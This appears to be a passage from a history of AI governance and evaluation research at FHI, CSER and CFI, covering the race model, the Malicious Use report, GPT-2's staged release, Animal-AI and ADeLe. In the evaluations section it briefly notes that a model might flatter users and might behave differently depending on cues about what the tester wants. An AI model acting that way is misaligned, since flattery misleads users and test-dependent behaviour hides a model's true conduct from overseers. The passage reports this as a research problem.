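Their original scoring method has held up better than the questions. They trained a version of GPT-3 to judge written answers so that people would not have to judge every one, and it agreed with human judges 90% to 96% of the time on the main models. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends the test beyond English, found that a language model's judgments match human opinion more closely than multiple-choice scores do.

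## Research on AI governance and misuse at Oxford and Cambridge, 2016–2021

Research on AI governance grew largely out of a worry that developers would not use the methods FHI's technical researchers were working on, because precautions take time and a company that took them might lose to one that didn't. FHI had a mathematical model of this problem several years before it had a governance programme.

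### A race between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, published as an FHI report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

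Two more numbers describe the race:

- Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ measures how much skill counts. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

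Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers considered this assumption fairly realistic, because AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. It values its own win *se* more than a rival's, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is more dangerous, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

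For two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so there is no danger. If each team instead knows its own capability, *x*, but not the other's, in equilibrium it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which here is *x*/2. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety of 0.8, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team still wins, but when both are weak the winner has chosen low safety, and the average chance of disaster is one third.

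If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between those capabilities divided by *e*, again up to 1. This is the highest level at which the other team has no reason to overtake by accepting more risk. A leader who is only 0.1 ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, and the average chance of disaster rises to five in twelve, or 42%.

The table gives the chance of disaster in this case and three others, calculated from the same formulas.

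| Teams | *e* | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team must then choose one level of safety for all circumstances, whereas learning that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives it a reason to take more risk. If teams know something, it can be safer for them to know everything, as in the third row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

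Armstrong and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. They also suggested steering research towards kinds of AI where haste brings little advantage. They advised that developers in a hostile race might do better to keep their progress secret, but secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would end the hostility.

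These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that a team that finishes second can never cause a disaster. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice customers may prefer a more reliable product. Every team is assumed to know exactly how much risk it is taking, and no government can punish it for taking too much. The finding about information concerns only what teams know about each other's capabilities. Knowing about each other's precautions could help, because teams could check that everyone was keeping an agreement to be careful. The model therefore gives good reason to worry about close races, but it is a poor argument against inspections.

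### Allan Dafoe's programme

Allan Dafoe, who had studied the causes of war and peace between states, was sketching a research field on these problems while still at Yale. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a notice from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation for a talk he gave there, contains an early outline. He thought the world needed solutions by an unknown deadline that might be close.

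Dafoe drafted a fuller agenda in July 2017, the year he founded the Governance of AI Program at FHI, and published it in August 2018 as *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). He asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company expects a breakthrough and, with a big push, could build systems within 6 to 24 months that outdo people at persuasion, cyber-operations or perhaps AI research. In this scenario, nobody knows which of these abilities will come first or how to make the systems safe. He described the governance problem as preparing for such a moment, so that the company, governments and the public would have good advice.

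He was most concerned about four possible catastrophes. Surveillance and automated weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. A country that feared losing its military advantage might start a war, or a crisis might move too fast for people to control. Developers might build superhuman systems that did not share human values. Even without any of these, competition could gradually force people to give up what they cared about.

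Dafoe divided the research into three parts and compared them to the work of planning a new city.

| Part of the agenda | Comparison with a city | Examples of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | What will AI be able to do, and when? How much time and money will safety take? Can outsiders tell whether a system is safe? |
| AI politics | The conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses | Will AI strengthen dictatorships? When might governments take control of AI research? How can countries avoid or end a race? |
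| Ideal governance | The master plan | What would people want from a global system of rules? Which institutions could reassure powerful countries and companies that it served their interests? |

The race model supported one of the agenda's main concerns, that hurried developers would neglect safety. But Dafoe also referred readers to a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge on the harm that calling AI development a race can do. Leaders who believe they are in a race may start racing.

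Dafoe warned that the agenda could feel like a "firehose" of questions, and he deliberately did not say which to answer first. He advised researchers to look for important questions that others were neglecting and that suited their own skills. This approach was sensible for a subject with few specialists, since political scientists, economists and lawyers could all find something to work on. It was much less useful to a government deciding what to do next.

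### Forecasts, China and sharing the profits

One early project was a 2017 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, whose co-authors included Dafoe and Owain Evans. They asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences when machines would be better than humans at every task. According to Dafoe, the median respondent put the chance at about 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty. He cautioned that AI researchers are not experts at forecasting, and that nobody knew whether their probabilities were well judged. Sandberg adds that respondents saw a real possibility of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and that surveys in 2022 and 2023 found shorter timelines.

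In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's AI capabilities and its strategy for leading the world in the field. Sandberg credits it with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. Such misconceptions can be dangerous because, in the race model, a leader that wrongly believes a rival is close will cut its precautions unnecessarily.

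In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and others at the programme proposed the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, so that people everywhere would benefit. Such a promise could also make the race to develop AI safer if people believed the company would pay, because those who expect a share of a rival's success have less reason to fear it.

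Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons about AI in the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Shahar Avin of CSER led the design of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore how competition over AI might unfold. He and his colleagues worked on it at FHI in September 2019.

In 2021 Dafoe's programme left Oxford to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

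### The "Malicious Use" report

The developers in Dafoe's scenario might be careless or under pressure, but they do not intend harm. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge also studied deliberate misuse. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Avin and FHI's Miles Brundage chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which FHI, CSER and CFI organised together. Specialists in computer security, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed most useful and practical.

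Brundage and Avin drafted a report from the notes and further research, and circulated it to the participants and other experts. It came out a year later with 26 authors from 14 institutions, by the count in Cussins (2018), *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Seven of them worked at FHI, four at CSER and three at OpenAI. The others included people from Open Philanthropy; the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group; the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Endgame, a computer security company. A grant from FLI helped pay for the work.

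In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They cited a survey in which most researchers thought AI was more likely than not to surpass people at every task within fifty years, but left the consequences for others to study. They also excluded accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers.

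They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims. It would also make new kinds possible, and attacks might become better targeted and harder to trace. They sorted the dangers into three areas:

- Digital security covers attacks on computers and on the people who use them. Fraudsters, for example, have had to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and writing a convincing one for a single victim. AI could remove the need to choose.
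- Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, and interference with systems such as driverless cars.
- Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. Brundage and colleagues were most worried about authoritarian states, but thought that democracies might also find it harder to hold truthful public debates.

They made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent and limit malicious uses.
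2. AI researchers should recognise that others may use their work for harm, let this influence what they study, and warn the people affected when they foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow good practices from subjects with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
4. A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

Few people would object to any of these, and it would be hard to prove that someone had ignored them. The more specific ideas appeared in a list of subjects for further research, mostly as questions, such as whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, whether companies could let customers use a powerful system without giving them a copy, and whether researchers should share sensitive work only with people they trust.

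These ideas were controversial because AI researchers usually published everything. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged the clear benefits of openness and warned that a company might use safety as an excuse to keep secrets from competitors. They therefore wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why in public. They also doubted that secrecy would be enough, because determined and well-funded attackers could steal the code. They cited export controls on encryption as an example of regulation that AI policy should avoid or copy only very cautiously.

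The authors disagreed about many things, including questions they thought only experience would settle. They were fairly confident that protecting people from manipulation would be harder than protecting computers from hackers, because software flaws can be repaired but there is no similar way to stop people from being deceived.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, although it usually took a few tries to get a good one. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version for the time being, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

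OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

In its case for CSER in the 2021 research assessment, the University of Cambridge claimed that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". Good evidence connects the report to the decision. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), written when the report came out, had already named risk assessments before publication and selective sharing as possible solutions. Brundage had since moved to OpenAI, and he, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the report and, with four others, the GPT-2 announcement. Dafoe and Ding commented on drafts of the announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and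 OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described Brundage as "heavily involved" in the decision.

It is much harder to show that the report caused the delay. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the report. As precedents, OpenAI cited debates in biotechnology and computer security and its own Charter, which said it expected to publish less for safety reasons. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., November 2019), OpenAI's full account of the release, does not cite the report either, even though Brundage co-wrote both. OpenAI had also been working out its internal policies on malicious use for two years before the report appeared.

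Cambridge also made the recommendation sound firmer than it was. The report asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication, without proposing a particular answer. The idea was also not CSER's alone, since OpenAI staff had helped write the report. Most likely, a small group of people at Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI developed these ideas together, and some of them were later in a position to act on them. The workshop and report probably helped, but OpenAI might well have withheld GPT-2 even without them.

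### The argument over the delay

Many academics who worked on language disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, said the common complaints were that GPT-2 was just a larger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. He thought the first complaint missed the point, because people often take a danger seriously only after someone has shown them what is possible.

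Howard was less sure about the delay. He estimated that another organisation could train a similar model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. He therefore expected the decision to give people at least a couple of months to prepare, as computer security researchers do when they report a flaw privately before publishing it. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might help defend against one could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

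EFF, where one of the report's authors had worked, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding the model was right. It objected to hints about dangers without enough evidence. The online magazine The Gradient published an appeal for the full model, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a defence of OpenAI, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The defence responded to comparisons between GPT-2 and Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

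The delay lasted longer than Howard's minimum. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show it could be done. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought these copies had made OpenAI's caution pointless. Peter Eckersley called the staged release "a useful experiment". He had co-written the "Malicious Use" report at EFF and by then worked for the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged.

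OpenAI used the nine months to study the model with four outside partners. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found its writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version released in August. This made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a program that recognised the model's writing about 95% of the time, but did not think this was accurate enough to use by itself.

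Solaiman and colleagues reported seeing people discuss misusing GPT-2 but finding no significant attempts to do so. They had mainly watched public forums, and acknowledged that they would probably miss the work of governments and sophisticated criminals. The finding is also a poor test of whether the delay helped. If nobody misused the smaller versions, that may be because OpenAI was careful, the models were not good enough to be worth misusing, or the danger was never very great.

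The experience also complicates the race model's conclusion about ignorance. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and it mostly failed to find out how their copies were progressing, so it could not judge how much time it would gain by being cautious. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI organisations talk to one another more before publishing. Knowing about a rival's progress may tempt a company to hurry, but it also helps a cautious company decide whether waiting will do any good.

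### Later law and practice

Staged release became a familiar option for AI developers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, recommended independent audits during a staged release. It also proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they criticised the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it could easily fail. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

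By 2026 several ideas from the "Malicious Use" report were common practice or law, but the evidence that the report was responsible is much stronger for some than for others.

Large AI companies now routinely use "red teams", people who try to make a system misbehave before its release. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do this kind of testing, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues had recommended red teams in 2018, but they took the idea from computer security and the armed forces, which had used it for years, so lawmakers and companies could have taken it from there too.

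The leading American companies also sell access to their best models over the internet without giving customers a copy. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had suggested that this arrangement might limit misuse, since a company can watch for abuse and cut off a user. But the business model already existed, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to keep a valuable model to themselves. OpenAI's early sharing of GPT-2 with selected researchers is a better example of the report's probable influence, because the same people worked on both.

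"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) also asked whether governments should monitor AI hardware and whether employees who exposed dangerous work needed protection. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the EU's AI Act uses training computation to help determine which models face its strictest rules. A 2025 California law protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. These measures address similar concerns, but military rivalry and the rapid progress of AI gave governments separate reasons to adopt them.

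Official documents provide only a little more evidence. A House of Lords committee and an American programme led partly by the Department of Homeland Security both cited the report in footnotes. This shows that people close to policy had read it, but not that they changed a decision because of it. CSER's researchers had a more direct opportunity to influence companies when they and the Partnership on AI worked on guidance for publishing AI research. OpenAI also took part, contributing what it had learned from GPT-2.

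## The Leverhulme Centre's research on kinds of intelligence, public stories and ethics, 2016 to now

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) kept the broad remit it had opened with, while the governance researchers worked mainly on competition and misuse. Its longest-running experimental work came from the project on kinds of intelligence, which compares the abilities of machines, people and other animals. A machine can be very good at one thing and very bad at another, so anyone who wants to use it safely needs to know its strengths and weaknesses.

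### Testing machines like animals

By 2019 AI programs could beat people at chess, Go and many video games. But developers usually tested a program on the game it was trained on, or something very similar, so a high score gave little evidence of what else it could do.

In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), for example, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trained a program on small square mazes until it could solve 99% of new ones. It then solved 78% of slightly larger mazes but only 41% of circular ones. A second program, which had practised on randomly placed walls and had never seen a maze, solved 39% of the circular mazes, so the first program's practice had taught it very little about mazes in general.

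Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem, since they cannot ask a crow what it understands. They put food where the animal can reach it only by using the ability they want to study, and they remove other clues, such as smells. They often count only the animal's first attempt. Beyret and colleagues copied this approach in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with realistic physics. The program being tested controls a ball that can roll and turn, and it receives images from a single camera. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and touching a red zone ends the test. Researchers can use walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to rebuild many classic animal experiments.

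In one test, food rolls out of sight behind a wall, and the program has to treat the food as still there, which chicks a few days old can do.

CFI's researchers launched the arena with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which 60 teams spent four months training programs. The competition had 300 tasks, each in three versions, for a total of 900 tests. Entrants could practise in the arena however they liked, but they did not know the exact tasks in advance, just as an animal would not (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019, *Challenge Accepted*). *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) compared the entries with a very simple program that moved towards anything food-coloured and away from danger. The table gives results for six of the twelve types of task.

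| Type of task | Simple program | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Getting food in simple settings | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| Choosing between two visible options | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Going round a barrier to reach food | 0% | 31.1% |
| Working out where food must be by elimination | 0% | 25.9% |
| Remembering objects that have gone out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8% | 9.5% |

On tasks where food sat on a support or fell from above, the better entrants scored lower on average than the simple program. Many did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained with food on the ground.

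Beyret and colleagues had expected people to pass almost every test. CFI's researchers checked this with children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tasks online. According to *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), the children did significantly better than 30 of the competition's programs on most types of task, including detours and hidden objects, but the programs matched them at basic navigation. The children also did badly at using tools, which may be partly due to the game itself, so failure there is weaker evidence that a machine lacks common sense.

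The tests remained difficult for later systems. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested Dreamer-v3, a learning program that had done very well at Minecraft. It would have come only 25th out of 64, even after practising on one version of every task, which the original entrants could not do.

In 2024 Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested three language models in the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models wrote short commands, such as turning 90 degrees, and received a picture after each set. They managed some of the easiest tasks but scored close to zero on most of the harder ones, well below the children. Steering was part of the problem. A model that turned halfway round in one command received no pictures during the turn, and models often lined up with the food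 and just missed it. The experiment could not show how much of the failure came from clumsy controls and how much from poor understanding, and all three models are now long out of date.

### Predicting where a model will fail

Language models made the project's original question more urgent, because the same model might answer a university mathematics problem and then get simple arithmetic wrong. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the designers of Animal-AI, is now CFI's director of research and has led much of its work on this problem. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper he co-wrote, reported that larger models gave more correct answers but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible but wrong answers. They still made mistakes on questions that people found easy, so users could not safely assume that a model would get those right.

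*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026, proposed a way to predict such failures. Its method, ADeLe, rates every question on 18 scales, most of them for an ability or a kind of knowledge. Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. In a classic test, children must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

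The researchers then rate the model on the same scales. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. To stop other difficulties from distorting the result, they estimate success at, for instance, level 3 on one scale using only questions that rate 3 or less on all the others.

If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question needs 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Researchers could not get this explanation from an average test score.

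Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. Many benchmarks tested something other than what their designers intended. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logic, also demanded a good deal of most other abilities. Other benchmarks were hard mainly because they combined many easy steps. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical ability.

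The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft, a partner in the work, notes in *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

To test the method's predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to use the ratings to estimate whether a model would answer a question correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.84. A language model trained specially for the job did about as well on familiar kinds of question, but took 300 hours to train for each model it predicted, compared with four seconds. The simple program's percentages were also more trustworthy, and it had a clearer advantage on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. (The 2025 paper gives 0.88 for GPT-4o on the first measure, which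 is not the same as being right 88% of the time.)

These are good results for text questions with answers that someone can mark. They are less informative about AI agents that work on a task for hours. Few of the questions tested social understanding, and the researchers acknowledged that the battery contained little interactive work. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions that cost less to run.

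For safety, the larger gap is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model might be able to give an honest answer and still flatter the user. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors hopes to extend the scales to such tendencies. This will probably be harder, because a model's behaviour may depend on cues about what the tester wants.

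### Stories about intelligent machines

Stephen Cave, CFI's director, worried about a public backlash against AI. CFI and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held workshops on the stories people tell about AI and published a report in December 2018.

Western stories mostly feature aggressive machines like the Terminator, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). In Japanese fiction, machines are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. The report also criticised films such as *Ex Machina* for sexualising female robots.

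Most real AI is software inside some larger system, so a human-like robot is a poor guide to it. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) mentions programs that help doctors detect breast cancer or emergency services respond to floods. People who expect a Terminator may worry about the wrong dangers and overlook programs that already make decisions about them. According to Gaskell (2019), the report recommended learning from the stories told about earlier technologies, bringing in a wider range of authors and characters, and giving the public places to discuss AI.

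CFI's researchers also surveyed a representative sample of the British public. *Scary Robots* reports that 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots. The survey presented eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. People knew the ones about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. They were more excited than worried about only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would help them live longer. Most respondents felt they had no control over how AI developed. They thought that companies or governments would decide, or that the technology would advance whatever anyone did.

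This shows that frightening ideas about AI are common in Britain, but it does not show that films caused them. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* can fear losing a job to a machine, and the fear may be reasonable. Better stories would help with misunderstandings, such as the belief that AI means robots, but would do little for people who understand the technology and object to who controls it.

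Kanta Dihal, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview on the Research Comms Podcast that the same few stories keep returning in the English-speaking West. This led CFI to start a second project on stories from around the world. The oldest story the researchers had identified was in the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes intelligent golden handmaidens to help him in his forge.

### Talk of an AI race

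The story that countries were in a race for AI, and that one of them would win, appealed especially to governments and companies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that this story was dangerous whether or not it was true.

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It encourages people to see other countries as enemies and careful public debate as a delay. If the talk leads to a real race, developers may neglect safety, as in the formal race model, and rival countries may come closer to war. The winner could also gain enormous power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to challenge the language of racing and offer alternatives, such as describing AI as a shared effort for the common good.

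The obvious objection is that politicians who avoid the word "race" will still have real rivals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that companies were competing for talented researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. Their argument is strongest where the facts are uncertain, because a government that constantly hears that a rival is about to overtake it may act before checking, and the rival may then respond in kind. The argument is much weaker once each side has good evidence of what the other is doing.

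The warning had little effect on how people talk about AI. The paper shared a best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics, but large technology companies have promoted a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a later study co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. Companies benefit from the idea of a race because it gives them an argument against regulation. In June 2026 Cambridge's Bennett School published a collection of essays opposing this idea, with contributors including a former Japanese foreign minister.

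### Present harms and distant dangers

CFI employed people who worried about biased software and people who worried about superintelligence, and outside Cambridge the two groups often had little to do with each other. In their 2019 commentary, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this separation deprived both groups of useful knowledge. Rules and institutions made for today's systems may still govern much more powerful ones, and research on why a system made a decision helps with both kinds of system. Present problems can also grow. For example, if faked recordings make it harder for people to agree on facts now, people may be less able to deal with a larger danger later.

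Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Jess Whittlestone of CFI thought the terms "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem. A summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes near-term issues as well understood and connected with recent progress in machine learning. Long-term issues may come from much more advanced systems, but they also include lasting effects that today's systems could have on international security and race relations. "Long-term" can therefore describe the technology, its effects, or how much anyone knows about them.

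Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replaced the single divide with four separate questions.

| Question | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the AI? | Systems that exist now | Much more advanced systems |
| When do the effects occur? | Immediately | Far in the future |
| How certain are they? | Well understood | Speculative |
| How extreme are they? | Effects of any size | Only the very largest |

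One example is a dictatorship that uses facial recognition to find its opponents. The technology exists and the immediate harm is well documented, but the effects could last for generations if nobody can organise against the government. Researchers from both camps have reason to study this, but one camp would overlook it if they relied on the old labels.

People on both sides can object that the real disagreement is about priorities. Those concerned with present harms say that talk of catastrophe takes attention from people AI is already hurting, and suits companies that would rather discuss the future than their current products. Several well-known AI ethics researchers made much the same criticism in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Those concerned with catastrophe reply that their subject is still more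 neglected, and that fixing a biased hiring program does not show how to control a machine more capable than people. Four scales make it easier to see where two researchers disagree, but not to choose whose work to fund.

The division has probably narrowed in the research. Hernández-Orallo signed FLI's call for a pause as well as a later statement on the risks of AI, and he has written papers on testing and safety with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He now sits on a scientific panel that advises the European Union's AI Office. Tests that predict where a model will fail are useful both to a hospital buying software and to a regulator worried about a disaster. Progress in AI has also weakened the distinction based on time, since companies already sell systems that would have counted as advanced in 2020.

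The disagreement about extremity has narrowed less. Better evidence about current systems may change people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but two researchers who both put the probability at 1% can still disagree about whether to spend the next year on preventing one or on helping people whom AI is harming today.

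## Where the centres' researchers went, 2017 to now

Many of these researchers have since left the four centres. Some run safety teams at AI companies, others advise governments, and a few have started non-profits or become professors. Ough credits the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with "a generation of researchers and leaders" who now work in companies, think tanks and government agencies. This is partly true, but one of the best-known alumni stayed for only six months, and several had chosen the subject before they arrived.

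### How the centres trained people

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) mainly trained doctoral students in computer science, who usually stayed for five years or more. It also took interns for a few months. Each intern worked on one project with a more experienced researcher as mentor, which let both find out, without a long commitment, whether the intern should apply for a doctorate.

This suited the AI companies. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that DeepMind's safety team would love to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. He advised students to take the harder courses in computer science and mathematics, publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, and find a supervisor with plenty of time for them.

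FHI started two programmes of its own in 2018. Its jobs attracted plenty of applicants, but according to Sandberg many seemed too attached to a narrow topic and had little interest in connecting it with other people's work. FHI therefore set up the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn from the people around them. Ough calls it "a revolving door of young talent". The hiring freeze of 2020 stopped FHI from taking new scholars.

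The other programme paid for 16 doctorates at Oxford in two years. Its students belonged to other departments in nearly every division of the university, including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. FHI also ran a summer programme for undergraduates.

Some postdocs at the two Cambridge centres left after two or three years, including Karina Vold at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and Adrian Currie at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Others stayed much longer. In its submission to the 2021 research assessment, the University of Cambridge lists Shahar Avin as employed since September 2015, Catherine Rhodes since January 2016 and Simon Beard since April 2016, all still in post. The list covers only people whose work Cambridge wanted to claim credit for, so they probably stayed longer than the typical researcher. By the time of the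 submission, CSER had also hosted more than 60 visitors.

### Twelve careers

The table shows where twelve of the best-known alumni went. People in this field change jobs often, so the last column gives the year for each post. Some older entries may be out of date.

| Person | Role at the centre | Later post | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | FHI, postdoc | Anthropic, co-lead of Alignment Science | 2025 |
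| Allan Dafoe | FHI, head of the governance programme | Google DeepMind, director of frontier safety and governance | 2025 |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI, doctoral student | Google DeepMind, leader of a safety and alignment team | 2025 |
| Anca Dragan | CHAI, founding professor | Google DeepMind, head of AI safety and alignment | 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | FHI, research fellow | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founder | 2026 |
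| Jade Leung | FHI, doctoral student and governance researcher | UK AI Security Institute, vice chair | 2026 |
| Markus Anderljung | FHI, governance programme | Centre for the Governance of AI, director of policy and research | 2025 |
| Jess Whittlestone | CFI, postdoc | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, head of AI policy | 2024 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI, doctoral student | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), professor | 2025 |
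| Owain Evans | FHI, researcher | Truthful AI, founder | 2026 |
| Katja Grace | FHI, researcher | AI Impacts, lead researcher | 2026 |
| Adam Gleave | CHAI, doctoral student | FAR.AI, chief executive | 2025 |

### AI companies

Leike went from FHI to DeepMind, where he worked on early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He remained an FHI research associate for a time, and one of Sandberg's photographs shows him at a discussion of AI safety there in January 2018. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 and in 2023 became co-leader of its "superalignment" project, which was supposed to work out within four years how to control superintelligent machines.

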